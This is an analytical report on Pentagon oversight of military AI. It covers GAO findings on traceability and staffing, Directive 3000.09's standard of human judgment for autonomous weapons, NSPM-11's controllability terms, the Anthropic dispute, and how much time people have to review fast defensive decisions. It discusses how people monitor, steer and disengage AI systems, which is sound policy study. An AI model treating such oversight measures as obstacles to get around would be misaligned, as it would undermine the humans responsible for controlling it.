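An investigator starts with the operating log, which gives her the image, the version and the nine seconds. She runs the stored image through the stored copy of version 4 and gets 0.93 again, so the checkpoint was running the software that the testers approved. The datasheet lists only 60 pictures of farm trucks with long loads, all taken around midday. The test report contains no tests after sunset, and the statement of use limits the system to daylight. Someone therefore allowed the software to be used at the checkpoint outside its approved conditions, and the training roll shows whether the operator had learned of the limit.

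She still doesn't know whether the pipes caused the high score. To test this, she can erase them from the image and rerun the classifier, or apply a method such as RISE. If the score falls to 0.2 without the pipes, she has good reason to think the network mistook them for weapons.

The amount of storage the log needs depends heavily on what the project keeps. At two megabytes per image, one image of each of 10,000 vehicles would take up 20 gigabytes. Continuous video at five megabits per second would take up about 54 gigabytes every day, which could be a serious burden for a small post with a poor data link.

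The example assumes that the developer hands over the datasheet and the training record. A company that sells a finished model may regard both as trade secrets. The government could still test the model and log its outputs, but the investigator could not discover that the training pictures contained only 60 loaded farm trucks.

### What officials told GAO about ten projects

GAO selected ten Pentagon components and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report at length, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defense agencies concerned with intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction, and the Special Operations and Cyber Commands. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself. The survey ran from 12 June to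 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to their project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. Setting up a body in guidance is only a first step, and Czyz points out that some of the projects were at an early stage.

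Six officials told GAO that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. The six teams have at least looked for risks, and it is hard to believe that a military AI system has none. The other four projects may be too new to have been tested, or their teams may not have searched very hard.

Accounts differ slightly on what four officials said about their project's requirements. KJZZ reports that the requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", while EconoTimes reports that none of them matched the tenets. Both accounts describe the formal requirements, not the finished product. A developer may keep excellent records without being required to. If it doesn't, though, the government has a weaker basis for demanding them, and a project that falls behind schedule can drop them without breaking any formal commitment.

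Seven officials expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. This matters mainly for governability, because a unit can't disengage a system for unintended behavior that nobody is watching for. Not knowing is more forgivable in a project that is years from the field, but monitoring is easier to design in from the start, since the system has to produce the right logs.

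Two written answers bear more directly on traceability. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force said industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. This is the missing datasheet from the checkpoint example, and it directly fails the 2020 text's requirement that data sources be transparent and auditable. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment. Much targeting work is classified, so the tools may be missing where an error would do the most harm.

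Ten answers can't support an estimate for the whole department, and GAO describes the survey as nongeneralizable. Officials counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so the ten make up less than 3 percent. They were also not a random sample. Even if they had been, four answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The survey also records what officials told GAO, not the results of an audit that tried to reconstruct a decision from a project's files.

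One case is enough for the survey to show that a problem exists. Each component answered for a single project, so the four answers about requirements came from four different parts of the department, and the problem isn't confined to one office. The survey ended five months before the January 2026 strategy, so the strategy didn't cause any traceability gaps the survey found.

### Three people for ten posts

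In 2023, the Responsible AI Division, the office in charge of the program, received authority for ten positions, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their parent office was being restructured. The parent office had reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department moved it under the official responsible for research and engineering.

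The division also runs the Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share solutions. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. During those months, four components had problems that they thought collaboration would have eased. One kind of problem is that components interpret the guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. If one service takes "auditable" to mean a full training record and another accepts a vendor's brochure, both can report that they follow the same principle.

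By April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway appeared, the department had not completed 29 of its 64 lines of effort.

Some of this decline looks like ordinary bureaucratic neglect. The council stopped meeting before Pete Hegseth took over the department in January 2025, and competition for staff time is enough to explain that. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department had plenty of principles but too little clarity about who was responsible for what. The empty posts are harder to explain as neglect, because by February 2026 the department was putting great effort into AI and had decided, or at least accepted, that this office would stay small.

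GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. A GAO representative confirmed that the Pentagon had made neither change by 22 October, eight days after the report came out, which is too soon to prove bad faith. The Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked when it would make the changes. Even if it carries out both recommendations, the tenets' authority will still come from a memo.

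### What the January 2026 strategy changed

Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department) puts speed first. According to GAO, the strategy calls for a wartime footing and an "AI first" force, sets new timelines for development, and tells the department to measure new AI by its effect on the mission. In a speech at SpaceX the same month, Hegseth complained that the department worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years".

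Hegseth's claim that delay is a greater risk than imperfect alignment may well be right for some systems. If a program that sorts maintenance requests is a year late, the delay may do more harm than the program's mistakes would have. The claim is much weaker for a classifier that marks people as targets, where a fault may kill civilians or the force's own soldiers before anybody notices a pattern. Hegseth doesn't distinguish between these kinds of systems, but the principles do, through words such as "appropriate".

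The strategy doesn't appear to repeal the 2020 principles. Nine months later, GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. But the strategy gives the term a new emphasis. According to GAO, it "clarified" that Responsible AI is to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and it made the objectivity of models a primary criterion in procurement. Usage policies are AI companies' restrictions on what customers may do with their models.

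A model with no such restrictions can still be fully documented, so the new emphasis doesn't contradict traceability. But a buyer can make only so many demands of its suppliers. The Air Force had difficulty because companies would not reveal enough about their models, and GAO's summary of the strategy mentions a demand for freer use but no matching demand for disclosure.

Hegseth also told the department's AI chief to bring existing policy guidance into line with the strategy, EconoTimes reports. This could lead the officials who issue the tenets and the Pathway to rewrite them, which no statute prevents.

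### Traceability and the vocabulary of NSPM-11

In June 2026 President Trump signed a directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines these four qualities, which do not include "traceable." The table compares the 2020 principles with their nearest equivalents in the memorandum.

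| 2020 principle | Nearest term in NSPM-11 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible: people use judgment and care, and remain responsible for AI | Accountability: commanders and agency heads remain responsible | Tied to duties on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties |
| Equitable: deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias | A ban on using AI to "embed ideological bias" | Does not deal with an accidental skew in training data |
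| Traceable: relevant staff understand the system, and its data and design are auditable | None | No duty of understanding, and no duty to keep build records |
| Reliable: testing within defined uses throughout the system's life | Reliability: performs as required under given conditions. Robustness: keeps its performance in varied circumstances | Robustness extends to conditions outside the intended ones |
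| Governable: staff can detect unintended effects and disengage or deactivate the system | Controllability: ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Steerability: ability to shape its internal behavior toward given objectives | "Corrective action" can include shutdown but doesn't name it |

NSPM-11 sets a stricter standard for robustness than the Pentagon's 2020 principle of reliability. The 2020 principle applies only within a system's defined uses, so a classifier approved for daylight could consistently fail at night and still comply. NSPM-11 requires developers to design for unintended conditions, which will certainly arise in war.

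An opaque system can satisfy the other new terms, which describe what a system does and whether people can change it. An officer can monitor the checkpoint software by counting its wrong marks, and withdraw it when the count gets too high. An engineer can steer it by adding pictures of loaded farm trucks and retraining it until the errors stop. Neither has to know why the network made the errors. If monitoring and steering work reliably, they may be most of what a commander wants.

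But correcting an error without diagnosing it involves guesswork. An engineer who doesn't know what data the network learned from may fix the error for farm trucks and leave the same fault in place for fire engines. So anyone who takes controllability seriously will want many of the records that traceability requires. The 2020 text makes keeping them a duty, while the memorandum leaves it to the engineer's judgment.

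Some provisions of NSPM-11 still push agencies toward record-keeping. No company may "materially modify" a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. To enforce this, the government has to know exactly which version it has, and that information is part of a build record. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and verifying AI within 120 days, or by early October 2026, and a policy on AI in national security systems that includes reporting requirements. Other provisions are likely to make traceability harder. Agencies must quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors, and these are largely commercial products of the kind the Air Force complained about.

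NSPM-11 does not cancel the Pentagon's principles. It rescinds National Security Memorandum-25, a 2024 White House document, and the associated guidance, but the secretary of defense issued the principles separately in 2020. The department must update its policies to be consistent with the new memorandum, which does not include traceability among the four qualities it lists. That omission removes a reason to keep the principle, but the department can still require traceability without contradicting the memorandum.

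A September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software still requires records of models and datasets, which suggests that the demand for records survived the change in vocabulary. If Czyz's distinction between a memo and an instruction holds here, this requirement has more force than the tenets did.

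## How much human judgment over force does US policy require?

US policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The rule comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under it, a commander may switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets at machine speed, as long as people have judged when, where and why to use it. President Trump ordered another update, due by about 3 September 2026, but no updated text was public by early December.

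### The central clause

The clause governs design, so a weapon complies if it allows human judgment. Because the clause names commanders as well as operators, a commander can exercise that judgment hours before a shot and far from the weapon. A separate provision requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive calls for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

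The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a rule strict enough for a weapon that hunts vehicles in a town could leave a ship defenseless against missiles. But it is hard to prove that someone has breached a standard that changes with the circumstances.

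A more concrete provision requires the weapon to complete each engagement within the time frame and geographic area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search an empty valley for thirty minutes. She has judged the risk to civilians in that valley for that half hour, and the munition may not carry on into the next village. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, and her judgment becomes less informed as either grows.

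### What people must understand about the weapon

The directive requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", gives "transparent feedback on system status", and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The interface must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A display showing that a gun was in automatic mode, was tracking two objects, and had 300 rounds left would do much to meet these requirements. It wouldn't need to show why the software judged either object hostile.

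Another clause requires designers to use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The phrase "explainable by" means that staff must be able to explain the technology, not that the technology must explain itself to them. An engineer who can describe a neural network's training data, design and known faults could arguably satisfy the clause even if nobody can tell why the network selected a particular truck as a target. The appropriate level of transparency depends on the harm that an unintended engagement could do.

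The U.S. Department of Defense also reprints its five AI principles in the directive and requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with them. Traceability therefore has a stronger basis in policy for weapons than for other military software, for which the department has relied mainly on memos.

### Testing and senior review

The directive requires realistic tests of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers have to look for unexpected behavior, and engineers have to test later changes to the software. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, so it doesn't demand zero errors.

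Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data. This helps a force respond when an enemy changes its camouflage, but a network that engineers retrain overnight may have a new fault, and the previous version's test results can't rule that out.

Unless an exemption applies, autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also check the testing, the legal review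 and compliance with the AI principles. The reviews give them a formal occasion to ask for the build records that traceability requires.

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if there is a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or in the countermeasures its designers expect from an enemy.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a loophole. It matters for the argument about speed because the arrival of a rival's faster weapon is the kind of event officials would describe as urgent. But the waiver covers only the reviews, so the testing requirements and the clause on human judgment still apply.

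It is also unclear how much practice the reviewers have had. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The department may have been building few such weapons, or the exemptions may have covered most of what it built.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 revision kept the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the revision partly to changes in the world and partly to a routine requirement to reissue directives. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change", and *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) also found no substantial change. Human Rights Watch agrees that the policy stayed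 much the same, but objects that this left the old weaknesses in place.

Some of the new wording bears on traceability. The revision added the AI principles, which date from 2020, and the clause on explainable technologies. It also added a geographic limit on engagements, where the 2012 text had only a time limit. In the clause on interfaces, it changed "traceable" feedback to "transparent" feedback, with little apparent difference in meaning.

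The 2023 text also set up a working group to support the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the approval requirements had not changed and that the group would gather the information senior leaders needed to decide.

### The exemption for fast defense

The exemption that matters most for machine-speed decisions covers certain operator-supervised weapons used for local defense. They may engage only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack has more incoming weapons than the defender can handle one by one. The weapon must be defending an occupied installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft.

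The directive doesn't explain this exemption, but the likely reasons are that a missile flying toward a ship is easier to identify than a fighter in a crowd, and that the crew could die if the response is late. The exemption thus allows for the argument from speed, but only in a narrow setting.

A similar exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels also requires the weapon to be operator-supervised and limited to materiel targets, but it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. This looser rule could become important as armed forces buy more drones, since taking time for an operator to check the target wouldn't put a crew aboard the drone at risk.

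One further exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, and another covers autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Exempt weapons don't need the senior review, but they must still undergo testing and legal review and meet the requirement for human judgment.

The directive doesn't cover some systems, including mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities. Software that attacks a computer network at machine speed therefore doesn't have to meet the directive's standard of human judgment, although other rules may apply to it.

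### A gun, a munition and a ranking program

| System | Category in the directive | Senior review? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | No, because it defends a crewed ship against a time-critical attack | Using it to attack targets ashore, or removing the sailor's ability to stop it |
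| Loitering munition that searches an area and picks its own target | Autonomous weapon | Yes, before formal development and before fielding | Having an operator select the particular target |
| Software that ranks targets for a person | Usually not a weapon system, but part of a semi-autonomous weapon if built into one | No | Letting it choose a target and order an attack without a person's selection |

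The gun's exemption depends on its use as well as its design. A regional commander who wants to use it in another role must make sure senior officials have approved that role. The sailor supervising the gun must also be able to stop an engagement in time, and whether that is possible depends on how many seconds the engagement lasts.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, seeks out and destroys radar transmitters. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. A US munition that worked this way would need both approvals.

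If an operator selects one tank on a screen and the munition follows it after losing the radio link, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank doesn't count as a specific group, so a munition programmed to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

Just Security describes a case that falls between these. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation it spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they did, they might attack a tank that was never in the formation, and the operator's original choice would mean little.

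The category also depends on how the department intends to use the weapon. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which could plausibly operate as autonomous weapons but reportedly wait for an operator to approve each target. A weapon with an intended autonomous mode needs the review even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. But a weapon may be technically able to operate autonomously without the department declaring that an intended mode. A force under pressure could then make the weapon autonomous by changing one software setting, although its commanders would still need approval for the change.

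Target-ranking software is the hardest of the three to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that cues targets to an operator or prioritizes them. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which would seem to leave out a program that sends a list of targets to an officer's computer. The directive could therefore cover a ranking algorithm when it is part of a missile launcher but not when the same algorithm runs at headquarters, where it may influence far more attacks.

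Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system once it can select targets and direct force without a person's intervention. They note that the definition already depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, yet people still read it as covering only drones and munitions. Their proposal would close that gap, but it would not cover a program that only ranks targets. If an officer accepts every suggestion after a glance, a person has still selected each target, and the directive has no test for how carefully the officer considered it.

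Suppose the post installed a gun that fired at trucks marked by the checkpoint software unless the operator objected. The gun would be an operator-supervised weapon defending an installation against a time-critical attack, and a program manager could argue that it needed no senior review because a truck is equipment. A reviewer might reply that the gun was targeting the driver. The directive doesn't address vehicles with people inside.

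### "A human is always in the loop"

Pentagon officials often describe a stricter policy than the one in Directive 3000.09. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that according to the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that act without further input from an operator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

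The officials may be using the phrase loosely. The statement to NOTUS also refers to a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which could include the decision to deploy a weapon. On that reading, the commander who sends out the loitering munition is in the loop. But the phrase usually means that the machine needs a person's approval before it acts, and a close-in gun in automatic mode fires without that approval.

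A Pentagon official made a narrower claim, telling Bloomberg News that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This could be true of current AI, particularly if the official didn't count older automatic guns as AI. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no direct denial from the Pentagon. Even if true, the claim describes present practice, which the department could change without breaching the directive.

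### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon has already said such a change is possible. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the process by which the armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but has not been released. Bloomberg reviewed it and described it in a June report republished by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as having a human in the loop, who initiates actions. It envisions a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

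This is the argument from speed in an official document, which is good evidence that military planners take the argument seriously, but not that they have acted on it. The sentence describes what "may" happen in the future, and doctrine doesn't approve weapons. An autonomous weapon would still need the approvals in Directive 3000.09 unless an exemption or waiver applied.

The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't provide them. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says that automation can't replace human thinking. The doctrine holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use.

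A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames, and pointed to new material on reducing civilian harm. Bloomberg noted that the revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

### The overdue update

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It called for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. It also required the new version to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

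The deadline passed about 3 September. No updated text was public three months later, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon was late or had issued a version without publishing it, or what any new version would change.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had written to Hegseth in June with six questions about the update. He warned that shorter testing, weaker safeguards or less human judgment could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in allied countries, which might then refuse to host US forces (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys.

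The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is flexible enough to stay in place through a major change in policy, so it probably won't be the best guide to what an update does. The Pentagon could keep the phrase and still speed up deployment by widening the exemption for supervised defense, dropping one of the two reviews, or letting a less senior official grant waivers. It could also tighten the policy without changing the phrase, for example by extending the directive to target-ranking software.

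### What Congress may write into law

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, so some senators want to put parts of it into law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Other provisions would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

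The bill doesn't define human judgment any better than the directive. But its rule on planning attacks could be broader in one way, because it would apparently cover the headquarters software that the directive probably leaves out. The reporting rules might improve traceability even more, since the Pentagon can't report an incident in any detail without records of what the system did.

Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who wrote some of the provisions, argued that lethal decisions need "a conscience, not just an algorithm". Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that innovation could make any policy outdated within six months. His objection applies more to detailed technical rules than to a general requirement for judgment.

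These provisions are proposals, and negotiators could change or remove them. When NOTUS described them, the Senate committee had approved its bill but the full Senate had not taken it up. National Law Review, writing after 30 September about another part of the same bill, still treated the final act as undecided.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Limits on autonomous weapons became the subject of a commercial dispute early in 2026. On 9 January Hegseth instructed the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

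On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it. In June Bloomberg still described Anthropic as a supplier of AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks.

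Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The first objection could lapse if the technology improves, though the second could apply even to a perfectly reliable weapon.

The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military use. Officials also hold the operator and the chain of command responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. NSPM-11 later added a practical reason for the Pentagon's view, ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which forces depend. A commander would have good reason to worry about a tool that its maker could withdraw during a war.

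Both sides accept that a weapon should be reliable before anyone uses it, and Directive 3000.09 already requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" in it. They dispute who decides when confidence is sufficient, and whether a person must make the final decision even when it is. Anthropic's position on the second question was stricter than US policy, which lets officials approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. A supplier knows its model's weaknesses well, while the military, which answers to elected leaders, knows more about the mission, so each needs the other's records to judge reliability well.

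### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planning team, Project Agincourt, wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

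Accounts differ on how much Congress has to do to create a new combatant command. Vincent reports that such a command needs authorization in law. In National Law Review's view, the president could create it under existing powers, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Hegseth may need legislation to get the special budget and buying powers he wants. The Senate committee's defense bill would authorize a similar command.

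The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. Many of these would not be autonomous weapons, because a drone can be unarmed or flown by a pilot on the ground. But on 1 October the Army ordered faster work on several kinds of autonomous system, including "autonomous fires", so that it can field them by fiscal 2028. Any of these systems that select their own targets will need both senior approvals within that schedule, unless they qualify for an exemption or the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

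## Which military decisions are too fast for a person?

Only some military decisions are too fast for a person to review. The clearest case is defense against a supersonic missile that comes over the horizon close to a ship, which can leave the crew about thirty seconds before impact. A large group of drones can also be too many for people to check in time, even if each drone alone would be slow enough. Most other deadlines, including those for planned strikes, depend at least partly on how fast a commander wants to act.

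### Physical and chosen deadlines

A physical deadline comes from the movement of something the commander doesn't control. If a missile is ten seconds from a ship, the crew has at most ten seconds to act. A chosen deadline comes from a plan, so a commander who wants to hit 200 buildings by dawn could order the attack for the following night instead. She may have excellent reasons not to wait, such as surprise or friendly troops under fire. But she is weighing the harm waiting could do against the harm a mistake could do, and she can also consider the value of an explanation.

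| Decision | What sets the deadline | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defense | The missile's speed, and how far away the defender can first detect it | About 30 seconds to two minutes for a low-flying missile aimed at a ship |
| Counter-drone defense | The drones' speed and number, and how far out the guards may act | Seconds to minutes |
| Electronic warfare | The speed of light for a jammer's response, a commander for the choice of tactics | Microseconds for the response, often hours for the tactics |
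| Cyber defense | How quickly malicious code spreads, and how the defender has divided the network | Too variable for one figure |
| Strike on a moving target | How long the target stays within reach | Often minutes |
| Planned strike | The commander's timetable and the size of her staff | Usually hours or more |

Several of these involve both kinds of deadline. In electronic warfare, a jammer can copy a radar pulse and send it back after a delay, making the radar show missiles that don't exist, as Boord and Hoffman explain in *Missile Defense Problem*. A real echo from 28 kilometers away returns in under 200 microseconds, so only a machine can fake one. But people can decide beforehand which radars to jam and when. In cyber defense, software may have to cut off an infected computer before an analyst has read the first alert, but the analyst can take much longer to decide whether to shut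 down a whole supply network.

With moving targets, the deadline is physical, but missing it usually does less harm. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) describes truck-mounted launchers that "shoot and scoot". If one is driving at 50 kilometers an hour toward a tunnel 5 kilometers away, an attacker has six minutes. If nobody fires, the truck escapes and may launch a missile later. That is serious, but the attacker can still hold fire when the identification is doubtful.

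### A missile that appears at the horizon

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 meters above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 meters. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. From a height h, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers usually allow for this by using four-thirds of the real radius. With h in meters, the distance in kilometers is then 4.12 × √h. The radar can see the missile once their two horizons meet:

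d ≈ 4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.6 km

A missile that flies at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this distance in 92 seconds. At 900 meters per second, it takes 31 seconds. A U.S. Navy budget document for fiscal 2018 similarly gives less than 30 seconds between the first chance to detect a supersonic sea-skimming missile and its impact.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. In one example, Boord and Hoffman allow 10 seconds between detection and launch. Assume the equipment needs all 10 seconds to confirm the detection, track the missile and prepare an interceptor, so any time a person takes is added to that. Assume also that the interceptor averages 900 meters per second and has to hit the missile at least 2 kilometers from the ship, because debris from a closer hit could still do damage.

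| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first appearance to impact | 92.1 | 30.7 |
| Less the missile's last 2 km | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Less detection, tracking and launch | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Left for a person, with one shot | 73.2 | 16.3 |
| Left for a person, with time for a second shot | 67.6 | 7.8 |

The last row allows two seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit. Against the slower missile, an officer has over a minute, enough to compare the track with airline routes or read a short explanation. Against the faster one, she has about as long as the operator at the checkpoint, and half that if she wants time to fire again after a miss. An officer who is expecting an attack could probably approve a launch in eight seconds, but she could hardly check the software's reasons first. Officers often have less time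 than the table shows, because jamming and radar reflections from the waves can hide a missile for some time after it clears the horizon.

The 1987 attack on the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf shows that a crew can have time to respond and fail to use it. According to Station HYPO, a naval history blog, an Iraqi pilot launched an Exocet missile from 22.5 nautical miles away, about two minutes before impact. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. When he did report an incoming missile, nobody passed the report to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, concludes that ships need to respond instantly even when they are not at war. That seems right, but automation would have helped the Stark first of all by getting the warning to that officer.

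### Decisions made hours before the engagement

The US Navy has addressed the speed problem by moving human decisions earlier. Ousborne wanted operators to control their systems through rules set in advance rather than by trying to react to each threat in real time. On the ships Whitely describes, the crew enters rules for semi-automatic and automatic engagement, then monitors the system as it tracks missiles and assigns weapons to them.

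Whitely's article uses an invented battle to show how the designers meant the system to work. Officers enter the rules early in the evening. Later, an aircraft leaves the normal pattern of airline traffic, and the software changes the aircraft's label from "assumed friendly" to "assumed hostile". When missiles separate from the aircraft, the label becomes "positive hostile". The officers begin in semi-automatic mode and switch to fully automatic for the last missiles, and the fight is over in under five minutes. One ship outside the group's data network survives because its system fires automatically.

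An officer can read such rules in the afternoon and object to them. If a neural network assigned the labels instead, she would have to rely on its test results, but she would still have hours to study them.

A US admiral told a conference that sailors on the destroyer USS Stockdale drew on data from their headquarters at least three times in the six to nine hours before a Houthi attack in the Red Sea (Defense One, 2025). The admiral said they adjusted their radar and tactics accordingly.

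A navy can also gain time by buying airborne radar and faster interceptors, so even a physical deadline depends partly on what a government bought years earlier. Zinger, in the *Johns Hopkins APL Technical Digest*, describes a concept from the 1970s in which an aircraft helps a ship hit low-flying targets beyond the ship's horizon. A radar 5,000 meters up has a line of sight of about 300 kilometers to the missile in the example, and the faster missile would need more than five minutes to cover that distance. This is an upper limit, because detecting the same object at twice the distance takes 16 times the radar power. In Boord and Hoffman's example, a missile flying at the speed of sound comes into view 56 kilometers away. An equally fast interceptor meets it at 26 kilometers, and one three times as fast meets it at 39.

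### Forty drones at once

Small drones are much slower than anti-ship missiles, but they can take off much closer to the target. The chief executive of a drone company writes in Fox News' *I'm a drone CEO. Our skies are dangerously exposed* that a drone launched from less than a mile away can arrive in minutes, and that guards have seconds to decide whether it is a threat. He has a commercial interest, but the arithmetic is plausible, since a drone flying at 20 meters per second covers a mile in about 80 seconds.

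Suppose 40 drones will reach a base two minutes after its sensors detect them. Four operators who need 20 seconds per target can review 24 in that time, leaving 16 unreviewed. The base could review all 40 with seven operators, or by cutting each review to 12 seconds. But if the attacker sends 80, the base needs 14 operators at 20 seconds per target. Drones are usually cheaper than trained people, so the defender probably can't add enough operators to keep up.

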